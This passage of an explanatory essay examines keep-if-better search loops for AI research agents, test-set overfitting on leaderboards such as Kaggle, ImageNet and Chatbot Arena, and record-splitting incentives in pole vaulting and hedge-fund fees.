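- a parallel branch without the simplification;
- a replacement for one mathematical function inside the calculation.

All five failed to beat the incumbent. The agent repeatedly wrote in its log that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of design, then proposed another variation. It tried something different in the sixth experiment, but the run crashed at the start. The agent fixed the bug and ran the experiment again, and it failed as well.

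Safdar and Saadeldin saw similar caution throughout the study. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the later phases, every proposal built on the best design so far, and the agent never went back to an abandoned one.

### How much of the caution came from the rule

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this behaviour to the workflow. The agent had one working copy of the code, ran one experiment at a time and had to build on the best version so far, so it couldn't develop two designs in parallel or combine two changes that had each failed alone. Any agent that followed these instructions would have looked like a hill climber, whatever its preferences.

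They offer three pieces of evidence:

- The share of experiments that changed the model's code, not just its settings, rose from 5% to 76% after the researchers expanded the agent's tools and instructions. The underlying model stayed the same.
- The agent sometimes planned to return to an earlier version if its current approach stalled, which suggests that it could consider backtracking.
- It retried some failed training methods when the researchers moved it to a new dataset.

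The jump to 76% is good evidence that instructions and tools shape what an agent proposes, but weaker evidence against the keep-if-better rule, because that rule stayed in place throughout. The rule allows changes of any size, but it gives an agent a reason to be cautious, since a new design has to beat a carefully tuned current best on its first attempt.

The researchers attribute both the retreat after bold failures and the reliance on a few well-known papers to the model itself. But the keep-if-better rule may also have contributed to the retreat, since an agent that gets no credit for a promising failure might sensibly return to small changes.

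They acknowledge that their division between workflow and model is a judgement. They studied one run of one agent on one problem, with no human researcher or alternative loop for comparison. The agent's access to papers, its permission to edit code and its instructions all changed at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also report, in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, that an earlier keep-if-better loop for training a four-legged robot drifted towards refining its best configuration. They replaced it with a system that ran eleven lines of research and recorded, before each experiment, a prediction that the agent couldn't edit afterwards. The drift disappeared, and about three quarters of the predictions were wrong. They tested the new system with and without a program that represented a researcher's tastes, and the version without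 it trained the best robot. They didn't run the old loop alongside the new system, so it isn't clear which change stopped the drift.

### Keeping other lines of search alive

One remedy is to keep several incumbents. *MAP-Elites*, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates into a grid by chosen features, which for programs might be length and memory use. A new candidate has to beat only the incumbent in its own cell. Suppose the overall record is 90 and the best short, low-memory program scores 60. An ordinary loop would discard a new program of that kind that scores 65, but MAP-Elites keeps it and can modify it later. As in novelty search, somebody has to choose useful features.

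*Island populations* separate candidates by ancestry instead. Several groups evolve independently, so an early success in one can't immediately displace candidates in the others. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs, periodically clears its weakest islands and restarts them with good programs from the surviving ones. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a smaller version for research agents, in which a few competing designs take turns and are compared after a fixed number of experiments.

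A loop can also return to an earlier branch. In *Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (2026), every experiment is a node in a tree, with its files saved. The program chooses its next step as follows:

1. If the current line of work still allows a refinement, try it.
2. Otherwise, pick an unused idea at random from a list.
3. Find an earlier experiment that is compatible with the idea, restore its files and continue from there.
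4. If no ideas remain, stop.

Failed experiments can be useful in a tree search even if the search never returns to them. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that its system often found its best candidate in the middle of a run or later, after earlier attempts had ruled out weak options.

Safdar and Saadeldin also propose reserving some experiments for bold ideas. For example, every tenth experiment might have to use a mechanism the agent hasn't tried, whatever its estimated chance of success. This would stop a failure from leading to a long run of small changes. But if the bold design gets only one attempt, an ordinary acceptance step will usually discard it before anyone has tuned it. *SoL-Pi* (2026) avoids this by starting with 152 proposed directions and developing selected ones in separate loops. None of these examples tests the remedy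 against a plain loop with the same budget.

### Judging ideas before running them

Rehearse, the system that Ji and Ding described in July 2026, keeps the single incumbent and changes how the loop chooses its next experiment:

1. The agent proposes five changes instead of one.
2. A language model compares every pair and predicts which change will help more. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, and a change gets a vote only if both answers agree.
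3. The loop runs the change with the most votes and keeps it if it beats the incumbent.
4. A memory stores the change and whether it worked. In later comparisons, the judge sees only past attempts similar to the ones it is considering.

The memory matters because predictions get worse as a run goes on. Ji and Ding tested judges on 366 pairs of changes from earlier research runs. Without any history, 82.8% of the judges' verdicts were correct at the start of a run, but only 56.9% were correct once the loop had accepted three or more changes. The judges also gave verdicts more often as the run went on. Late in a run, accuracy was 83.5% with the selective memory and 70.8% with the full history.

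Ji and Ding then compared the system with a plain keep-if-better loop. Each run had 100 experiments, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Task | Plain loop | Rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model, reduction in prediction loss | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| Classifying images, relative gain in accuracy | 2.10% | 2.85% |
| Forecasting a time series, reduction in squared error | 40.1% | 54.0% |

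The parts were also tested separately on the language-model task. Proposing several changes and running the first gave 6.9%, no better than the plain loop. Choosing among the changes without the memory gave 8.4%, so proposing more changes helped only when the loop could choose among them.

The budgets were equal in training runs but not in total compute, because Ji and Ding didn't count the extra proposals or the 20 judgements before each experiment. This extra compute may be small compared with half an hour of training, but it could be decisive when testing a candidate takes a second.

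Rehearse also doesn't force the agent to explore, and a cautious judge could reject unusual ideas. But it doesn't rule out a whole direction after one failure, and 87% of the changes it kept belonged to families that had also produced failures. For example, lowering one training setting hurt the model, while raising it helped three times in a row.

### Simple loops with the same budget

More elaborate searches don't always beat a simple one. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about four dollars, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. Each method could test its programs on a few public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

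| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score, 5 public cases | Score, 50 public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of revisions, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 | 1,562 |
| Short chains, mostly from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 | 1,557 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 | 1,489 |
| Many separate programs, no revisions | 96 | 1,426 | 1,399 |
| ShinkaEvolve, with an archive of programs | 27 | 1,402 | 1,412 |

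The long chain is closest to a plain keep-if-better loop, and it scored higher than the archive method on average. With five public cases, the method that mostly restarted from the best program beat the long chain by a statistically significant 85 points. With 50 cases, the differences among the revision methods were no longer significant. Starting from the best program gave no clear advantage over starting from scratch.

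Programs from the archive filled almost half of each prompt, leaving fewer tokens for new attempts. OpenEvolve, which combines MAP-Elites with islands, did even worse in a separate batch, about 200 points below both short-chain methods. Xu and colleagues ran their own adaptations of these systems, and 26 or 27 programs may be too few for an archive to help. Doubling ShinkaEvolve's budget still left it 108 points behind the method that restarted from the best program.

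Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, also found little benefit from keeping more candidates. Their loop uses a language model to generate 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, keeps the best edit if it at least ties that program's score, and repeats. On the Erdős overlap problem, they compared it with methods that kept several top programs, added dissimilar ones or evolved separate subpopulations. With the same number of model responses, none did significantly better than the simple loop, and most did worse. On a problem about sets of integers, the loop and the alternatives they tried performed about equally. However, they tested most of the alternatives only on the Erdős problem, because it needed the fewest rounds.

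The budget can change which method performs best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, suggests why simple loops can do well with language models. The robot searches made random changes to networks, so they needed poor intermediate steps to reach a distant solution. A language model can rewrite a program or change several settings at once, which may carry it past the local optimum in a single proposal. If all its proposals fall in a region with only one local optimum, accepting worse candidates wastes time.

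Li compared the keep-if-better rule with simulated annealing on two tasks, with three runs each. The two methods practically tied at tuning a program that predicts income, but keep-if-better needed about 13 evaluations and annealing about 28. On a cancer-classification task, keep-if-better averaged 95.9% accuracy and annealing 94.1%, a gap of about two patients in a test set of 114.

Li also ran three agents in parallel with different instructions on the income task, and they did no better than one agent. Anthropic, however, has found that assigning different directions to parallel agents can help. All of Li's agents settled on similar settings. A conventional optimisation program found an unusual combination that none of them proposed, and it scored slightly higher than their average. A more tolerant acceptance rule can't help with a combination that the agent never proposes.

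Li's tests provide little evidence about long plateaus, where continuing other lines of search should matter most. The simple loops stopped after two rounds without progress, and the annealing runs lasted at most about ten rounds. By comparison, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent ran twelve experiments without a new best result before the researchers intervened.

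## What years of leaderboards show about overfitting

A research field that shares one public test set can work like one large keep-if-better loop. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone, according to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In theory, this much reuse could make scores worthless, since the majority-vote attack raises them far above chance without any learning. In 2019, researchers at Berkeley looked for this kind of overfitting in two ways and found much less than is possible in theory.

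### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle randomly splits the test set of each competition into a public and a private part. Competitors receive all the test examples without the answers and submit a prediction for each. During the competition, the leaderboard shows only the public scores. The private scores appear after the deadline and decide the winners. The public part is therefore a selection set, and the private part gives a held-out score on the same kind of data.

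Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They studied the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy most closely, using three increasingly sensitive checks:

1. They plotted private against public scores for all submissions. Under heavy overfitting, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 competitions the two rose together. In the other one, the organisers confirmed a problem with how they had split the data.
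2. They repeated this for the top tenth of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Of the four largest competitions, two showed almost no gap. In one, public scores were about a point too high, and in one the private scores were higher.
3. They compared each submission's gap with the gap that a random split of its own errors would produce. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially in the top tenth, and least common among teams' first submissions.

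The third result is what mild overfitting would look like. But the check treats submissions as unrelated, although many teams use the same software. Also, with 200,000 test examples, even a negligible gap counts as statistically significant.

The average gap was usually within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger positive gaps. One had the faulty split, and the other four had little data: one had a public part of 90 examples, two had private parts of 209 and 100, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. The busiest competition received 35,247 submissions without visible overfitting, but its public part had almost 250,000 examples. Larger datasets also reduced overfitting in the controlled experiments with language models.

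Kaggle is a favourable case, though, because competitors know that the private score decides the prize, so they gain nothing by tuning to the public part. A company that wants to advertise first place on a public leaderboard has no such reason to avoid tuning to it.

Averages over thousands of submissions also show little about who comes first. In the 2014 Higgs boson challenge, nearly 2,000 participants tried to find signs of the particle in collision data. Physicist Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to overfitting, because the team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The challenge used its own metric, so it wasn't in Roelofs and colleagues' sample. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the private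 leaderboards because its designers also saw submissions overfit to the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, shows competitions with persistent gaps between public and private scores.

A fall in rank doesn't prove overfitting, however, because noise can reorder teams when many of them have nearly equal scores. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a leaderboard for search engines, where the top entry ranked third or fourth on average on private queries. There were only 45 private queries, against 5,793 public ones, so luck could easily explain the change.

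### New test sets for old benchmarks

The image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had no hidden half to check against, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same source, and two of the researchers labelled them, a job originally done by paid students. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 Flickr photos from about the same years as the originals and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. They then ran published models from a decade of research on both new test sets.

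Every model did worse on the new images. Some examples, in percent correct:

| Test set and model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
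| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

By one measure, the drop on ImageNet equalled about five years of progress. At first sight, it looks like the result of years of tuning to the same images.

The drop could come from overfitting through reuse of the test set, harder new images, or luck in which images the researchers drew. Luck alone can't explain it, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones, which come from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more accuracy than the older ones.

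The opposite happened. These straight lines fit the accuracies, in percent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

A one-point lead on the original CIFAR-10 images became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new ones. The order of the models barely changed. If some research groups had tuned to the quirks of the original test set more than others, their models should have dropped in the ranking.

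Harder images are the more likely cause. The crowd workers saw a grid of photos and picked those that showed, say, a particular breed of dog. Some correct photos were picked by nearly everyone and others by only some workers. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos, with different rules for how often workers had to have picked a photo:

| Rule for choosing photos | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy, points |
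|---|---|---|
| Match the original set | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers removed wrong labels from all three sets by hand and tested the same models on each. So a detail of how people choose photos can move accuracy by 14 points.

The comparison can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same number of points, because the order and the slopes would be the same. The Kaggle data help here, because a random split would reveal a uniform inflation, and the average gaps there centred on zero.

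Stable rankings are also weaker evidence about the record itself than about the field as a whole. On the original ImageNet images, the best model was 0.4 points ahead of the fourth. On the new images, both scored 72.2%, but the former fourth ranked first and the former leader third. The margin of error is about a point, so these differences are too small to tell which model is better.

Later work supports the wider pattern. The Max Planck essay describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order, though accuracies rarely carry over from one dataset to another. A record accuracy of 82.9% is therefore a better guide to which design is stronger than to how often it will be right on other photos.

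### Why reuse did so little damage

One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers in effect run the Ladder themselves. Another is that common training methods can produce only a limited range of models, few of which would happen to fit a test set's quirks. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour either.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offered a third explanation, that competing models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have agreed on 62%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

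This similarity leaves less room for selection to favor lucky scores, as it does with versions of one language model. Designs found by automated search are also similar. Among 20 high-scoring designs from one such search on CIFAR-10, pairs agreed on 97.6% of images.

On ImageNet, where the models' average accuracy is 75.6%, agreement of 85% implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' results. If 66 equally good models with unrelated errors were scored on the 50,000-image test set, the best score would be about 0.45 points too high. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the excess to about 0.3 points. The excess is small even without this similarity because the test set is large.

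Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test before any score was likely to be off by more than a percentage point. The standard formula gives 257,397 models for ImageNet. Accounting for the similarity between models raises this about fourfold. The limit rises to 100 million under the stronger assumption that all models get the same easy images right and err independently on the rest.

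These totals apply to models chosen in advance. When researchers learn from earlier scores, the guarantee has to cover every possible sequence of scores, and for just two published scores on 50,000 images there are 2.5 billion possible sequences. The calculation therefore can't show that ten years of reuse was safe. Mania and colleagues regard model similarity as one of several explanations that work together. The simplest of these, large test sets, fits both the Kaggle exceptions and the laboratory results.

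### Breaking the submission limit

The best-known scandal over test-set reuse involved ImageNet's annual challenge. Its organisers kept the answers to 100,000 test images on a server and allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that period. Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%, better than Google's 4.82%. The organisers barred the company from submitting for a year. Baidu apologised and later dismissed the scientist who had led the team.

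The extra submissions broke the rules, but it's less clear how much they improved the score. With 100,000 images, the error rate has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good models with unrelated errors would look about 0.18 points better than it was, and models with similar errors would gain less. So luck alone probably didn't produce the whole 0.24-point lead. But a team that used each score to plan its next submission could have gained more than this estimate.

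### Overtuning in a single search

Individual searches usually have far less data than ImageNet. Before training a model, people have to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as how quickly it learns. They usually try many combinations on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies what happens when this search goes on too long.

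Suppose three successive incumbents have error rates of 20%, 18% and 17% on the validation set, but 21%, 19% and 20% on new data. The search ends with the third, although the second's error rate on new data is one point lower. This loss is called *overtuning*. The three-point gap between the third's error rates on the validation set and on new data is a separate problem, because a validation score can be too good even when the search has picked the right settings.

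The researchers reanalysed large collections of past tuning runs and found that overtuning was usually mild. In about 10% of cases, though, the search ended with settings that did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. Ending up with a worse model is stronger evidence of damage than an inflated score, and it happened in ordinary searches without any cheating.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

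Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models without a fixed test set. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead to about 52%.

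*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Meta's total was 43 when versions on a separate leaderboard for images were included. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. They disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

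To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

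The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives conflicting results. In one passage, the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

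The disagreement is partly about what to count. The simulated versions differ in true quality, so the gain from picking the best one is partly real and partly luck. Arena's estimate covers only the luck, and it is plausible for that purpose. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high.

New votes don't remove the real gain, and Arena doesn't think they should, because it sees helping companies find their best model as part of a benchmark's purpose. But the best version on Arena is the one that Arena's visitors like best. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data to test how far the gains carry over to other tasks. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks.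 Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results had closely matched the main leaderboard's, but that match may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The experiment makes overfitting to Arena plausible, but it didn't measure overfitting on Arena itself.

Unequal access to data adds to the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena responds that every company may test as many versions as the system can handle, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that large labs submit more because they build more models.

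In its first public response, Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena hadn't addressed the paper's point that a company can see the private scores before it decides which version to release. The policy therefore doesn't prevent a company from selecting the version that scored best.

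Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks scores from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had dropped without notice, compared with 47 on the official list. But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions, for example at three per company, but the policy includes neither rule.

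The stakes have since risen. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

### Narrow leads and leaked answers

The ImageNet result depended on comparing models that were often many points apart, but adjacent models on language-model leaderboards can be nearly tied. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six tests. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming no private testing. The median lead was about a sixth of its standard error.

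The ranking at the top of SWE-bench Verified is similarly uncertain. When Xu and colleagues redrew its software tasks at random, the two tied leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place system came first 26% of the time. They put 13 of the 173 systems in a leading group that the test couldn't reliably rank. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 points to the top score, and more than one point on seven of them.

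None of this shows overfitting through reuse, since a new, secret test of the same size would have the same problem. But the problem does mean that we can't use the reassuring 2019 finding, that better models stay better on new data, to judge most of the small leads that companies now announce.

Leaked answers are a more direct threat to rankings. ImageNet models mostly learned from the same training images, but language models learn from huge collections of web text, which can include the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a study of 20 benchmarks, reported in November 2026 that some base models, which companies release before any further training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking.

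Leaked answers disrupt the ranking because they help some models more than others. If every model had seen the same answers, the order might have survived, as it did on ImageNet. The Max Planck essay recommends training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. It also warns that on popular benchmarks that rank models across many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders.

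### Real gains that explain little

Some critics of record-chasing accept that the scores are real but object that papers report ever better numbers while explaining less about why a method works. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that chasing the state of the art crowds out interdisciplinary work and cooperation between rivals. They also fear that it encourages claims of superhuman performance, and that disappointment with AI will follow.

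Comparisons with older methods give this complaint some support. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automated search to tune the LSTM, a design from the 1990s. The tuned LSTM beat newer designs that had been presented as improvements on it. Melis had also won the Higgs challenge, and later studies that resampled the data found his first place to be solid.

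Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach found a similar pattern in software that recommends products or films. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), they examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods often outperformed six of those seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

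A new record can be misleading even without overfitting. Suppose a team spends a month tuning its new method, which scores 84%, and compares it with the 81% that an older method scored in its original paper. Both numbers may hold up on new data. But if a month of tuning would also have raised the older method to 84%, the team has learned nothing about whether its idea works. A held-out test can't reveal this, but tuning both methods with the same budget can. Xu, Han and colleagues did that and found that short chains of revisions outscored more elaborate evolutionary searches.

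Claims of superhuman accuracy need a similar check. Recht and colleagues changed the average accuracy of the same ImageNet models by 14 points just by choosing different photos from the same pool. A model that beats a human score on one set of photos may do so because of how people selected the photos.

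## How people behave when only a new record pays

People who earn a flat bonus for each new record can hold an improvement back and release it in small steps, collecting the bonus several times. Until the last step, the record is below what they can already achieve. An optimisation program, by contrast, submits each candidate as soon as it has one, so the record rises whenever the program finds something better.

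### One centimetre at a time

Pole vaulters can hold back part of an improvement because they choose the height of the bar before they jump. A vaulter who clears 6.25 metres with five centimetres to spare gets credit for 6.25. In the long jump, officials measure the jump itself, so an athlete could hold back only by jumping short on purpose.

Armand Duplantis of Sweden has set 15 pole vault world records, starting with 6.17 metres in February 2020. *Married man 'Mondo' Duplantis says trying for pole vault records* (Maguire, 2026) reports that he has raised his own mark by one centimetre every time. The current record is 6.31 metres, set in Uppsala on 12 March 2026, which World Athletics, the sport's governing body, confirmed in July (*Ratified*, 2026).

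The bonus for a record depends on the meeting. Duplantis received £74,000 for his record in Tokyo in 2025, according to BBC Sport's *How much does Duplantis get for breaking world record?* (2025), and his sponsor reportedly pays bonuses too. A narrow miss shortly before the Paris Olympics cost him $50,000, according to Robinson's *$50,000 per cm* (2024). At $50,000 per record, 15 records would earn $750,000, compared with $50,000 for a single jump from the old record to 6.31 metres. His actual total is different, since the official bonus for his first record was only $6,000, according to Juck's *The Duplantis World Record* (2022).

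Sergey Bubka, of the Soviet Union and later Ukraine, had done much the same a generation earlier. The IAAF, now World Athletics, credited him with 17 outdoor and 18 indoor records. His outdoor records rose from 5.85 metres in 1984 to 6.14 metres in 1994. The first eight added between one and six centimetres each, and each of the last nine added exactly one.

In 1988 the Soviet authorities were paying Bubka $385 per record and planned to raise this to $2,950, according to Sports Illustrated's *Coming Up Roses* (1988). By July 1991 he was earning far more from the West, with $30,000 to $40,000 from organisers and about $90,000 from a sponsor for each record, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bubka Vaults 19-11 3/4 to Set Outdoor Mark*. His last record won him a $130,000 Ferrari, according to The Moscow Times' *'Flying Ukrainian' Vaults to New World Mark*. Tom Jennings, who sometimes acted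 as his agent, said in Sports Illustrated's *A Sky-high Milestone* (1991) that Bubka had "learned to slice the bacon very thin".

Bubka probably could have jumped higher than he did, at least sometimes. When a French rival took the record from him in Rome in 1984, he took it back within ten minutes by clearing a bar three centimetres higher. He told Sports Illustrated that he often jumped only as high as he needed to win. On one record vault in 1992, he seemed to clear the bar by about two inches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bubka Bumps His World Vault Record to 20-0 1/2*.

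Raising the record in small steps makes sense even for a vaulter at his limit, because the lowest height that counts as a record is also the easiest to clear. Duplantis needed all three attempts to clear 6.25 metres in Paris. *Mondo Duplantis relishes win at lakeside pole vault event* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he failed twice at 6.32 in August 2026. He told Robinson that he sometimes clears the bar easily and sometimes couldn't have gone a quarter of a centimetre higher. He also said that crowds want to see a record and don't care about the margin, but admitted that he thinks about the bonus.

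Bubka's largest step is harder to explain by the bonus alone. In 1985 he went straight from 5.94 to 6.00 metres, skipping five possible records. Being the first person over six metres presumably mattered more to him than they did. He later said he hadn't expected to manage it that day, according to World Athletics' *Bubka reminisces on 'mission impossible' six-metre vault* (2025).

Skipped record attempts are stronger evidence that bonuses affect behaviour than small steps are. Holly Bradshaw, a British Olympic medallist, told BBC Sport that Duplantis has sometimes cleared 6.10 metres and then stopped, which she takes as a sign that the meeting offered no record bonus. Bubka replied "For a car, yes" when a meeting director in London once asked him to try for a record.

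A failed attempt is harder to interpret. In March 1991 Bubka missed three times at 20 feet (about 6.10 metres) at the world indoor championships in Seville. A week later he cleared that height in San Sebastián and reportedly received up to $50,000 for the record. Some reporters suspected he had missed on purpose in Seville. Jennings disagreed, because a record at a world championships would also have been worth a lot of money.

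An athlete has little to lose by waiting to set a new record when no rival is close. On the night Duplantis failed at 6.32 metres, the runner-up had cleared 6.16, so nobody else was about to break the record. An athlete who waits still risks injury and decline with age. Researchers with several rivals working on the same benchmark have more to lose by waiting.

### Paying only for gains above the peak

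Paying for the size of a gain removes the simplest reason to split it. Hedge funds, which invest money for wealthy people and institutions, commonly pay their managers this way. The manager receives a share of the profit, but only of profit that lifts the fund above its previous peak, called the *high-water mark*:

fee = p × max(V − H, 0)

Here p is the manager's share, V is the value of the fund and H is the high-water mark. Whenever V exceeds H, H rises to V.

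Suppose p is 20% and the mark is 100. If the fund falls from 100 to 80, it has to gain 25% before the manager can earn another fee. A recovery to 96 earns nothing, although it is a 20% gain. A recovery to 110 earns 20% of 10, which is 2. Without the mark, the manager would get 20% of the whole gain from 80, which is 6, and investors would pay a second time for profits they had already paid for. (These sums leave out the yearly management fee and the effect of taking fees out of the fund.)

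Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (2003) found in *High-Water Marks and Hedge Fund Management Contracts* that hedge fund fees amount to a claim on a significant share of investors' wealth, and that the high-water mark limits the value of those fees.

Even paying only for new records can favour small steps. *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* models a manager who does best by beating the fund's previous high by small amounts. A large gain earns a large fee now but raises the level the fund must beat to earn the next one, so smaller gains give the manager a steadier income.

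### Gambling below the peak

A fund far below its peak gives its manager a reason to gamble. Suppose the fund stands at 80, the mark is 100 and the manager has two options for the coming year:

- The safe option takes the fund to 84 for certain.
- The gamble takes it to 110 or 50, at even odds.

Investors should prefer the safe option, because the gamble averages only 80. But the safe option earns the manager no fee this year, while the gamble has an even chance of earning a fee of 2, for an average of 1. This average is calculated the same way as expected improvement, with the fund's peak as the record. In *High Water Marks*, an earlier version of their paper, Goetzmann and his co-authors concluded that managers have an incentive to take risks.

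The incentive can disappear if the manager expects to stay. Suppose that after this year the fund doubles, whichever option the manager chose:

| First year | Fund after doubling | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option, 84 | 168 | 13.6 |
| Gamble succeeds, 110 | 220 | 24 |
| Gamble fails, 50 | 100 | 0 |

The gamble now earns 12 on average, less than the 13.6 from the safe option. A fund at 50 has to double before the manager earns a fee, so the first-year loss that seemed free costs the manager later fees. The longer the manager stays, the more the fees depend on how well the fund grows overall.

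Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, proved a more general version. Their manager is indifferent to risk and has a contract with no fixed end date. The manager keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets rather than borrowing as much as possible and betting it all, even though the fee rewards gains and doesn't punish losses. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that the incentive to gamble comes from combining this kind of fee with a fixed end date, not from the fee alone. The manager still takes more risk than would maximise the fund's long-run growth.

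Real contracts can end early, which can lead managers to take either more risk or less. In the model from Drechsler (2014), *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, managers reduce risk after losses if investors are quick to close a failing fund, if the management fee is high, or if the managers have poor prospects elsewhere; otherwise they gamble. Being free to leave makes managers take more risk, even when they would never leave. Leaving a fund that is far below its peak becomes attractive only if the manager's risk-taking is limited, because without limits the manager can try to win the losses back.

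The data support part of this theory. *Tournament behavior in hedge funds* reports that managers are significantly less inclined to increase risk after poor results if their pay depends on a high-water mark and the fund is in little immediate danger of closing. Managers with a lot of their own money in the fund also increase risk less often. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds*, however, finds that managers gamble when a fund's value has fallen very low. The findings are compatible if those funds were likely to close soon, since their managers then had little future income to protect. Neither result comes from an experiment, and cautious managers may choose different contracts.

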